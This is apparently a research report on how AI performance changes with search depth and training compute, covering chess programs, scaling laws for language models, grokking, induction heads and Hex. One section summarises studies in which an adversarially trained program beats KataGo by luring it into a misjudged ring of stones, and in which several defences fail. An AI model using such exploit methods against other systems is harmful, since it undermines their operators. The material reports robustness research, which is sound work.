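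Suppose White can give up the queen and force checkmate on the third move, which is ply five (three moves by White and two by Black). A program that searches four plies finds only the loss of the queen and rejects the move. If it searches five, it finds the checkmate and plays the sacrifice. With a branching factor of 6, four plies take about 1,300 evaluations and five take about 7,800. Extra compute between those budgets may change nothing, and a graph of the program's success on this position against compute would be a single step.

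Averaging over many positions hides the sudden step at which each one is solved. Suppose a test set has 1,000 positions with one winning combination each, 100 of them at every depth from 3 to 12 plies. Each extra ply of search solves 100 more positions, so each doubling of compute solves about 39 more, and the total rises in a straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis. By the working definition given earlier, every newly solved position is qualitatively new behaviour. An observer could predict the total after the next doubling quite well, but could not predict which positions would be solved without knowing the depth of each combination. Finding those depths usually takes the same search.

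Chess programs still often change their choice of move at depths where their ratings have almost stopped rising. Heinz reports that when the program Crafty searched 347 positions to 14 plies, each extra ply from 9 to 14 changed its choice in 15% to 17% of positions. Heinz's own program, DarkThought, still changed its choice in about 15% of positions at 16 plies. In 14-ply searches by both programs, 30% to 50% of the new choices were moves that the program had not ranked first at any shallower depth. Many of these changes presumably replaced one good move with another, because the Elo gains would not have shrunk if deeper searches had kept finding decisively better moves.

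The depth limit of a search can also cause a characteristic error that Hans Berliner named the horizon effect. Suppose White's bishop is trapped and Black will capture it at ply four. White can first offer a pawn that Black has to take, which delays the loss of the bishop to ply six. A program that searches four plies doesn't reach the delayed capture, so it scores the line as losing only a pawn. It may give up another pawn on its next move for the same reason.

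Searching deeper only moves the horizon, the depth at which the search normally stops. Programmers therefore let the search continue past that depth when captures or checks are still to come, until the position is quiet enough to evaluate. This fixes common cases with little compute, but the search still misses a slow threat beyond the horizon if no captures lead up to it.

### Perfect play

In a finite game, additional search must eventually stop improving the result a program can guarantee. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. A program that follows the proof never loses, and no amount of compute can give it a better guarantee. With more compute, it might still raise its rating against fallible players by choosing, among the drawn moves, those that set traps.

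Chess is far from this point. With a branching factor of 6, searching an 80-ply game to the end would take about 10⁶² evaluations, and a thousand times more compute adds four plies. A flat curve in self-play is poor evidence that a program has little room to improve, because two copies with the same weakness can draw when neither can exploit it. The increase in draws between copies of Fritz 6 is therefore poor evidence that the program is approaching perfect play, even though most experts believe that perfect chess is a draw.

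### Games in which deeper search plays worse

Nau proved in 1980 that more search can make decisions worse. In the simplest of Nau's trees, every position has two moves. A winning player has one move that keeps the win and one that loses it, while a losing player loses with either move.

Suppose the evaluation function judges each position correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, and the program chooses at random between moves of equal value. Working up the tree gives these chances of choosing the winning move:

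| Search depth in plies | Correct decision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 3 | 83% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 6 | 67% |

This happens because minimax picks out errors. If White is winning and Black is to move, both of Black's replies lose. Minimax takes the lower of the two estimates, so it scores the position as a win only if both are right, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. Searching more plies gives errors more chances to reach the top of the tree. As depth increases, both of White's moves tend to get the same value, and the choice between them becomes close to random. Nau proved this for nearly all evaluation functions and all but a few trees of this kind, provided the search doesn't reach the end of the game.

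Chess programs evidently don't behave like this in general. Errors in real games are far from independent, because a player who is a queen ahead is usually still ahead two plies later. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, a 1994 study by Don Beal and Martin Smith found that chess programs played better with deeper search even when their evaluations were random numbers. A plausible reason is that the search favours positions in which its own side has many moves, and those positions tend to be good in chess. It favours them because the highest of many random numbers tends to be larger than the highest of a few. Between 0 and 1, the best of four averages 0.8 and the best of nine averages 0.9.

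Even so, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found positions in two chess endgames, the sliding-tile 8-puzzle and a modified version of the board game kalah where looking further ahead made decisions worse. The problem is worst when there are many moves to choose from, neighbouring positions differ a lot in value and the evaluation function has only a few possible values.

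Monte Carlo tree search can also make worse decisions when given more compute. Nguyen and Ramanujan generated artificial games in which they could set how unforgiving the play was. At a "critical rate" of 1, every position with a winning move has exactly one, and any other move loses. They ran the search on 500 games per setting, with budgets from 10 to 100,000 visits. Extra visits made decisions worse in every set-up they tried at a critical rate of 1, but the effect almost disappeared at 0.5.

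The theorem shows that this can happen even with a perfect evaluation function. If the search spreads its visits evenly, it compares moves by the average value of the positions below them. In a game with two moves per position and a critical rate of 1, the share of winning positions deep in the tree approaches the same number whether the first move was right or wrong, so the averages converge and the program ends up choosing at random. The theorem requires a very large bonus for neglected moves: with a budget of 100 visits, c must be about 330, compared with 0.5 in the example above. In the experiments, the effect appeared at much lower values of c.

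Nguyen and Ramanujan checked how realistic these games are by measuring critical rates in chess with deep Stockfish searches. In 40% to 50% of the positions they sampled, more than 90% of the alternatives to the best move changed the outcome. It is still unknown whether Monte Carlo tree search gets worse with more visits in ordinary chess. They recommend that users plot performance against search budget for their own problem before relying on extra search.

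### Blind spots in Go programs

Strong Go programs can be used to test whether more search makes up for a faulty evaluation function. KataGo, the strongest public Go program, learned by playing against itself. It runs a Monte Carlo tree search guided by a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat KataGo, using about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The attacker loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

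The attacker won every game against KataGo without search. It won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. At ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Increasing the search from 4,096 to ten million visits, a factor of about 2,400, gained KataGo about 460 Elo points against this attacker but left it about 160 points behind.

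Search helps so little because the network wrongly rates the ring as safe both now and in most of the positions that the search reaches, so averaging more of them reinforces the same wrong evaluation. The search can correct the error only by reaching positions where the capture is close, but the moves the network suggests direct most visits elsewhere. This resembles a horizon effect that lasts for dozens of moves.

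People can exploit the same weakness. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The researcher, playing by hand, also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tried three defences: training on positions from the attack, nine alternating rounds of training an attacker and a defender, and replacing the type of neural network with a transformer. New attackers beat all three, mostly with variants of the ring:

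| Attack and defender | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original ring, undefended KataGo | 4,096 | 97% |
| Original ring, undefended KataGo | 10 million | 72% |
| Long ring, defender after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| Long ring, defender after nine rounds | 4,096 | 4% |
| Ring around a small group, defender after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Larger ring, KataGo of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
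| Ring, transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

Eight times more search nearly eliminated the long-ring attack, but a different ring still won 42% of games against the same defender at 65,536 visits. So when more search defeats a single attack, that is weak evidence that search has fixed the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without a ring, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits and less often at higher visit counts.

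Changing the evaluation protected KataGo against a known attack far more than searching longer did. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. A newer, larger network trained this way, using only 32 visits per move, won all 50 games against the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, for about half as long as before, and it won 47% of games against the same network using 4,096 visits per move.

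## Learning from data

Training KataGo on positions from the ring attack helped it more than longer search did, because training changes the evaluation that search relies on. How much a system gains from longer training depends on the kind of model being trained, and some kinds stop improving early.

### The shape of a learning curve

A learning curve shows how a learner's error falls as its training data or training compute grows. For language models, the error is usually the average loss per token on text the model has not seen. A token that the model gave a probability of 40% has a loss of −ln 0.4, or about 0.92.

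Loss falls predictably as the network, the data and the compute grow, and it does so as a power law, as Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, puts it. A common form is

L(C) = L₀ + a × C^(−b)

where C is training compute, L₀ is a floor, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. Ten times more compute multiplies the excess over the floor by 10^(−b), wherever on the curve one starts.

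Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small transformers on web text and found L₀ = 1.9, a = 86.2 and b = 0.093. Putting numbers into the formula gives:

| Training operations | Loss | Excess over the floor | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 4.70 | 2.80 | 0.9% |
| 10¹⁷ | 4.16 | 2.26 | 1.6% |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.73 | 1.83 | 2.4% |
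| 10¹⁹ | 3.37 | 1.47 | 3.4% |

The last two rows extrapolate beyond the trained models. The last column is e^(−loss), a kind of average probability. Each tenfold increase in compute removes 19% of the excess loss, so the first lowers the loss by 0.54 and the third by 0.35. Halving the excess takes about 1,700 times the compute.

The floor exists because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can be sure how a stranger's sentence will end, however much they have read. The height of the floor depends on the text and the tokens, and Gundlach and colleagues list estimates from other studies ranging from 1.68 to 2.01.

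A network of fixed size has a higher floor of its own. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the loss of a transformer with N parameters, trained on D tokens, as 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. Suppose a developer starts with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, and then uses extra compute either only for more data or for more data and a larger network in equal proportion:

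| Compute | Loss, more data only | Loss, more data and larger network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| 10 | 2.33 | 2.32 |
| 100 | 2.19 | 2.13 |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 2.00 |

A billion-parameter network can never get its loss below 2.04, even with unlimited text. A larger network gets below that within a thousandfold increase in compute. With only ten times the compute, the two reach almost the same loss.

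An earlier study shows that such curves can be very regular and still lead to wrong advice. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found power laws that in some cases spanned more than seven orders of magnitude with no sign of flattening, although they noted that the curves must flatten eventually. They concluded from their fits that a developer with ten times the compute should make the network about five times larger and use only twice as much data. Hoffmann's team later found that both should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues cite work that traces the error to small models, a parameter count that left out part of the network, and one training setting that should have changed with scale. They calculate that following Hoffmann's advice instead had the same effect, at 2023 budgets, as using 3.7 times as much compute.

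### Learners with a ceiling

Some learners stop improving because no setting of their parameters fits the data. For example, a program might fit a straight line to examples of y = x², with x spread evenly between −1 and 1. The best line is flat, at y = 1/3, and its mean squared error is 4/45, or about 0.089. The program gets close to that line with a few dozen examples. A million examples would bring it closer, but the error would stay at about 0.089.

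If the programmer adds x² as a second input, the error falls to zero. Researchers call such inputs features, and a linear model can only weigh the features people give it. The list of features it could need grows quickly with the number of inputs. For example, a panel might have 1,000 switches and a lamp that is lit when an odd number of three particular switches are on. Knowing the state of any one or two switches doesn't help predict whether the lamp is lit. If nobody knows which three switches matter, a linear model needs a feature for every possible trio, about 166 million in all.

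Models that count word sequences have a different limit. Such a model might predict whichever word most often followed the last three words in its training text. After "The surgeon who trained the nurses", it uses only "trained the nurses" and will tend to predict "were" where "was" is right. More text can't fix this, because "surgeon" is outside the three-word window. A wider window could include it, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion pairs, 125 trillion triples and about 6 × 10¹⁸ sequences of four, most of which will never appear in any training text.

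A learner whose performance must eventually level off can still improve with more data for years. In 2007 Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google counted sequences of up to five words in as many as two trillion words of text, and their translation system was still getting slightly better with each doubling of the data.

Neural networks with several layers learn their own features, because training adjusts the early layers as well as the last one. If an output depends on only three of many switches, such a network can learn to respond to those three without a separate parameter for every possible trio. This is probably the main reason deep networks have kept improving where older methods stopped, though they do so only when developers enlarge the network along with the data.

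### Recurrent networks and transformers

Even among networks that form their own features, some gain more from compute than others. Before transformers, the usual language model was a recurrent network called an LSTM. It reads one token at a time and stores what it has read in a fixed-size list of numbers. A transformer can instead look back at each earlier token directly.

Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same text. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the beginning of a passage as well as the transformers did, but predicted later tokens less well. This is what one would expect if an LSTM's fixed-size record of the passage loses detail that a transformer can still look up.

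For the LSTM, Gundlach and colleagues found a = 39.7 and b = 0.067, with the same floor of 1.9. Ten times more compute removes 14% of the LSTM's excess loss, compared with 19% for the transformer. Halving the excess loss takes about 31,000 times as much compute for the LSTM and 1,700 times as much for the transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolated to the compute of leading models in 2017, the ratio is about 77.

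The LSTM had not reached a ceiling in these experiments. The fitted curve implies that, with enough compute, it would match any loss a transformer can reach, so the transformer's advantage is efficiency. But because this advantage grows with scale, it leads to new abilities at any budget someone can afford.

Most other improvements they tested did not have this property. When they removed four of the changes engineers had made to transformers since 2017, the exponent moved only from 0.093 to 0.089. All the gains they could measure directly at small scale, including the switch from LSTMs, came to less than a factor of ten. They estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023, most of which comes from extrapolating the difference between two slopes.

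The total is therefore very sensitive to the measured difference in exponents. If that difference were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves still fixed to the data at 10¹⁶ operations, the total could be anywhere from 485 to about 36,000. The LSTMs used to fit the slope also had at most about 20 million parameters, and researchers have put far less effort into tuning large LSTMs than large transformers. An earlier study of speech models also found a steeper slope for the transformer, so that result seems fairly secure, but the size of the slope at modern budgets is a guess.

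An algorithm that improves faster with compute may look unremarkable, or even harmful, in a small test, which makes its value at scale hard to forecast. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a design saves 10% of the compute in a small training run and 75% in a run 100,000 times larger. Developers would have to fund the larger run to discover the larger saving.

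Better data also reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public training recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. They had to judge the models by fairly easy benchmarks, because losses are not comparable between models trained on different text, and 10¹⁹ operations is a tiny run by current standards.

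### OpenAI's loss curve

Companies rarely publish the losses of their largest models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives OpenAI's and proposes the loss as a common measure for developers. Perplexity is e^(loss), so log-perplexity is another name for the loss. The figures are for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, before the developer trains it to follow instructions or solve problems.

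*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports the loss of 13 models on the same unseen code from OpenAI's own software. The evaluation organisation METR fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the right token therefore used to rise by 2% a year and now rises by 17%. These factors multiply across tokens, so the probability of predicting an entire 100-token passage used to grow about ninefold a year and now grows six-million-fold.

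Under the usual formula, the decline in loss would have slowed. If compute grows by the same factor every year, each year removes the same fraction of the remaining excess loss, and therefore a smaller amount. For the decline to accelerate, compute must grow faster, the scaling curve must improve, or both. OpenAI's chart doesn't show which occurred because it plots loss against date. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same models plotted against training compute.

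Forum commenter gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep stretch is OpenAI catching up, and it should end. This explanation fits the timing well, although gw offers it as a default hypothesis and does not claim to know.

Part of the shape could also come from the measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays concerns that the set of unseen code is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The split matters because the loss is an average per token. If a text has 100 tokens and a loss of 0.90, the total is 90. A tokenizer that splits the same text into 90 longer tokens gives a loss of 1.00 for an equally good model. If uncorrected, this change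 would make improvement in the years after GPT-4 look smaller than it was, but it would not affect the steep improvement from one 2026 model to the next, since those models came later. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artefact, and that seems right.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss values as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. A large change in ability accompanied the fall of 0.15 from GPT-4 to the newer model. How much that fall matters depends on the floor, which nobody knows for this code. If the floor is 0.5, the newer model removed 37% of GPT-4's excess loss above it. If the floor is 0.7, it removed 71%, leaving little more to remove.

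Models' abilities have also improved a great deal with little change in loss. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar losses, so OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later training and from models that reason before answering. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

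Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates this for open-weight models. Among reasoning models with equally good pretraining, a combined capability score rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov warns that the figure may not apply to the leading companies' models. Still, it suggests that loss accounts for something like half of recent progress, a large share for a single measure but not enough to forecast from loss alone.

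Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now chief science officer of Anthropic, replied by publishing the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan uses loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and adds that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. A model's loss can even be completely unrelated to its ability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its loss is infinite.

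A low loss is also not enough to predict which abilities a model will have. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear where on OpenAI's axis. Du and colleagues found that exam scores began to rise at a loss of about 2.2, but they learned this only by training models past that point.

### Learning that arrives late

A smooth loss curve is weak evidence about what goes on inside a network, because very different learning processes can evidently produce the same sort of curve. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports power laws in transformers that learned to predict random walks on random networks of points, even where the data had no power-law structure. It also reproduces the known scaling laws for language using transformers with only two layers and a context of 100 tokens.

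Researchers have to examine a network's internals to find changes of mechanism, and they have done this most thoroughly for small models that learn arithmetic. In *Grokking* (2022), Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round after 96 as hours do after 12. They trained it on half of the 9,312 possible problems and tested it on the other half. After fewer than a thousand training steps, it answered the training problems almost perfectly but did badly on the rest. It needed close to a million steps, roughly a thousand times as much compute, to answer the unseen problems equally well. They called this delayed generalization grokking.

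After 10,000 training steps, and even after 100,000, the network appeared able only to memorise, but it generalised with further training. Under this report's working definition, that is qualitatively new behaviour from training compute alone.

Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what such a network computes in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums modulo 113. After training, it does the following:

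1. It places each number on a circle, so that the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113, for some whole number k.
2. It combines the sines and cosines of the two angles with the identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, which gives the sine and cosine of their sum.
3. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1 if c is correct and less than 1 otherwise.
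4. It adds up the scores for several values of k.

The last step is needed because a single circle separates neighbouring answers poorly. With k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the answer next to it scores 0.998. Adding circles widens the gap. Modulo 7, for example, k = 1, 2 and 3 together give the right answer a score of 3 and every wrong answer −0.5. Nanda's network used five values of k.

The network changed much more gradually inside than its test results suggested. For roughly the first 1,400 steps, it memorised the training examples. From then until about step 9,400, the trigonometric method developed, but the memorised answers still interfered and performance on unseen sums stayed poor. The memorised part faded and the test loss fell sharply only in the next few thousand steps. Weight decay, a common training rule that continually shrinks all parameters a little, seems to drive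 this change. Thousands of separate memorised answers need larger weights than one general method, so shrinking the weights favours the general method.

Nanda and colleagues could watch this happen because they devised measures for it. One was the loss on unseen sums after removing everything from the network's output except the five circles. This loss began to fall well before the ordinary test loss did, and would have given an observer thousands of steps of warning. But they chose this measure after studying the finished network, and another network might settle on other values of k. They also tracked how strongly the weights concentrated on a few circles, whichever those were. Someone who already suspected a method of this type could have used that second measure in advance.

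Grokking on this scale depends on special conditions. The delay shrinks or disappears with more training examples and lengthens steeply with fewer. Power and colleagues measured this on a task of combining rearrangements of five objects, like the cups earlier. Near the lower limit on training data, each 1% reduction in data increased the typical time to generalisation by 40% to 50%. Large language models see most of their text only once or a few times, so they have less opportunity to memorise everything first and generalise long afterwards.

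### Copying from earlier text

Language models go through at least one abrupt change. If an article mentions Lise Meitner and the name "Lise" appears again some paragraphs later, a good guess for the next word is "Meitner", even if the name was not in the model's training data. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, studies the part of a transformer that makes such guesses.

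The simplest version uses two attention heads. A head in an earlier layer stores, at each position, which token came just before. A head in a later layer, called the induction head, attends to positions where the stored token matches the current one and raises the probability of the token at those positions. If "Lise Meitner" appeared earlier in the text, then at the next "Lise" the induction head attends to "Meitner", because the token stored there is "Lise", and makes "Meitner" a more likely prediction. A standard transformer needs at least two layers for this because the second head uses the first head's output.

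Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In those with more than one layer, induction heads formed within a narrow window early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. During the same window, the models became markedly better at using earlier text. Afterwards, their loss was about 0.4 lower on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th, so they gave the right token about 1.5 times the probability at the later position. The overall loss curve shows only a small bump at this point and is otherwise smooth.

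One-layer models showed no such change until the researchers altered the design so that a single layer could do the matching. This is good evidence that induction heads cause the improvement in small models. For larger models, which have many layers of other mechanisms, most of the evidence is that induction heads and the improvement appear together.

The result may also explain some older observations. Kaplan and colleagues noticed a conspicuous lump in their otherwise straight curve where the best network changed from one layer to two, and they left the one-layer networks out of their fits. The lack of induction heads in one-layer networks is a plausible cause. Difficulty copying from far back could likewise explain part of the LSTM's poor performance on later tokens.

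This change came after a similar number of training tokens in models of different sizes, so someone could have used a small training run to predict fairly well when it would happen in a large one. But only people already comparing the loss on early and late tokens in the context would have noticed it, because it barely shows in the average loss.

### The same training, a different result

Timing is harder to predict when chance determines whether a network finds the better method. In Zhao and colleagues' addition experiments, described earlier, networks of the same size fell into two groups depending only on their random starting weights and the order of the data.

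The difference can be invisible on the standard test. *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2020) trained 100 copies of one pretrained language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. But on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. Some copies had apparently learned mainly to check whether the two sentences share the same words, which works well enough on the standard test.

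Two networks can also answer every problem correctly using different methods. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that some networks trained on modular addition average the two points on the circle and compute the answer from that average, rather than adding angles as Nanda's did. A researcher whose warning measure was based on the first method could have missed the second.

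A single training run is therefore one draw from a range of outcomes. A forecaster can estimate how likely each outcome is by repeating small runs with different random seeds, which takes little compute. Nobody repeats the largest runs dozens of times, so the range of outcomes for those models is usually unknown.

### A jump that theory can derive

Physicists have studied learners so simple that they can calculate exactly when the learners will generalise. In the best-known case, a hidden rule has 1,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. To classify an input of 1,000 random numbers, the rule multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and answers "yes" if the sum is positive. The learner receives inputs labelled with the rule's answers and picks any set of ±1 weights that reproduces all of those answers.

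The chance that a wrong candidate survives follows from geometry. If a quarter of its weights are wrong, the angle between its weights and the true ones is 60 degrees, and it disagrees with the rule on 60/180, or a third, of all inputs. It gets 1,000 examples right with probability (2/3)^1,000, or about 10⁻¹⁷⁶. But there are about 10²⁴³ such candidates, so about 10⁶⁷ of them should survive. The same count for other candidates gives:

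| Wrong weights | Error on new inputs | Candidates | Survivors after 1,000 examples | Survivors after 1,500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 10⁸⁵ | 10¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 15% | 25% | 10¹⁸² | 10⁵⁵ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 25% | 33% | 10²⁴³ | 10⁶⁷ | 10⁻²¹ |
| 50% | 50% | 10²⁹⁹ | 10⁻² | 10⁻¹⁵² |

After 1,000 examples, nearly every remaining candidate gets about a third of new inputs wrong. After 1,500, the only candidate left is almost certainly the rule itself, which makes no errors. The learner is never nearly right, because candidates with few wrong weights are too rare to outnumber the others before they too disappear.

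By this count, the jump comes at about 1,450 examples. That is an overestimate, because a few unusual sets of examples leave huge numbers of surviving candidates and raise the average. In 1990 Géza Györgyi used methods from the physics of magnets to place the jump at about 1,250. If the weights can be any real number, there is no jump, because some candidate always lies a little closer to the truth. The error then falls smoothly, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples.

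The learner's training error is zero the whole time, so it doesn't indicate that a change is coming. The theory predicts the change, but only because the theorist knows the form of the rule and can count the candidate rules.

In this model, the jump depends on the number of examples, and the calculation assumes that the learner can somehow find a surviving candidate. The best fast method that theorists have analysed needs about 1,490 examples to find the rule. Between 1,250 and 1,490 examples, there is enough data to identify the rule, but the fast method fails. A learner that tried all 2^1,000 candidates would succeed, so compute can replace data in this range in principle, though no computer could do the search.

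Actual networks have real-valued weights, which training adjusts step by step, so the model does not apply to them directly. Noa Rubin, Inbar Seroussi and Zohar Ringel (2023) derived a comparable jump for two-layer networks, one of which learns modular addition. No one has yet shown that anything similar governs the abilities of large language models.

### Progress that the loss does not show

The lamp and its three switches are a useful last case because the loss stays flat for a long time and then drops, and researchers know why. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Boaz Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on such problems. The networks did no better than guessing for most of the training, then solved the problem fairly abruptly.

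Barak and colleagues showed that the network makes gradual progress before its answers improve, rather than finding the solution by luck after a long random search. At the start, each training step changes the weights of the relevant switches very slightly more than the others. The difference is too small to affect the answers, but it accumulates. Once those weights stand out from the rest, the network's answers improve quickly. The number of steps needed rises steeply with the number of relevant switches, about as one would expect if the network had to distinguish the right combination from every other one.

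Progress was visible in the greatest distance that any weight had moved from its starting value, which rose while the loss was flat. Unlike the five circles in Nanda's network, this measure requires no knowledge of the solution, so an engineer could monitor it during a first training run. It shows that a network is learning something, but it still takes a person who knows what to look for to identify what the network is learning and whether it will matter.

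## Networks that search and search guided by networks

A game program can improve its network by training it on the results of its own search, and the better network makes the next search more effective. Other networks play well with hardly any search, and some seem to have learned to look ahead internally. What these systems gain from extra compute depends on where the search happens and whether it can run for longer.

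### A program that learns from its own search

In 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that started with random moves and the rules of the game. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it trains:

1. In each position, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search with 1,600 visits. A neural network suggests which moves to try and estimates who will win.
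2. The program plays a move, favouring those with the most visits, and continues against itself until the game ends.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its suggestions come closer to each move's share of the visits, and its estimate comes closer to the actual result.
4. The adjusted network guides the search in the next games.

Suppose the network gives a move in the corner 70% and a move in the centre 30%, but the search spends 1,200 of its 1,600 visits on the centre move. Training then pushes the network towards 25% and 75%. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the error it reduces is

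(z − v)² − Σ π ln p

where z is the result (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the network's prediction of it, π is a move's share of the visits and p is the probability the network gave that move. In the example, the second part falls from 0.99 to 0.56 once the network agrees with the search. The next search starts from the better suggestion and can spend its visits looking further ahead.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days and compared it with earlier programs, allowing five seconds per move:

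| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

Without search, the network was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which searched on 176 graphics processors. Search added 2,130 Elo points. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 211,000 against the full program. At the smaller version's speed, five seconds would allow about 20,000 visits, so each doubling of search added roughly 150 Elo points. The larger network was slower and would have made fewer visits in that time, so its gain per doubling would be somewhat higher.

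AlphaZero, which followed later that year, applied almost the same method to chess and shogi as well as Go.

Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero learned smoothly. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, describe the same training as large improvements followed by plateaus. Under either description, particular skills arrived at unexpected times, and nobody could have predicted them from the rating alone. AlphaGo Zero understood ladders, long capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, only late in training, although human beginners learn to read them early. It also came to prefer corner sequences that professionals had not known.

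Self-play trains a network only on positions that its own games reach. That is probably why KataGo, which learned in a similar way, misjudged the rings described earlier.

### Training and search in Hex

The best measurements of how much search a given amount of training can replace come from Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and each pair of snapshots for the same board size played 1,024 games. Jones also used MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of up to 9×9, as a fixed reference.

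For each board size, Jones plotted the best rating that any model reached with a given amount of training compute. The curve starts flat at the level of random play, rises by about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute, and flattens again at perfect play. On the rising part, a model should score about 95% against one trained with a tenth of the compute. Perfect play takes about seven times as much compute with each step up in board size, so a 9×9 board takes roughly 118,000 times as much as a 3×3 board. Curves fitted to small boards predicted the results on larger ones well.

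Jones wondered whether the curves would contain spikes, which might mean that a model had learned some key insight, but found none. This is good evidence that playing strength in Hex is predictable, but weaker evidence that nothing sudden happens inside a model. Each point on the curve is the best of many training runs, and a rating averages over many positions, so either could hide an abrupt discovery. Jones also warns that the smoothness may be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules.

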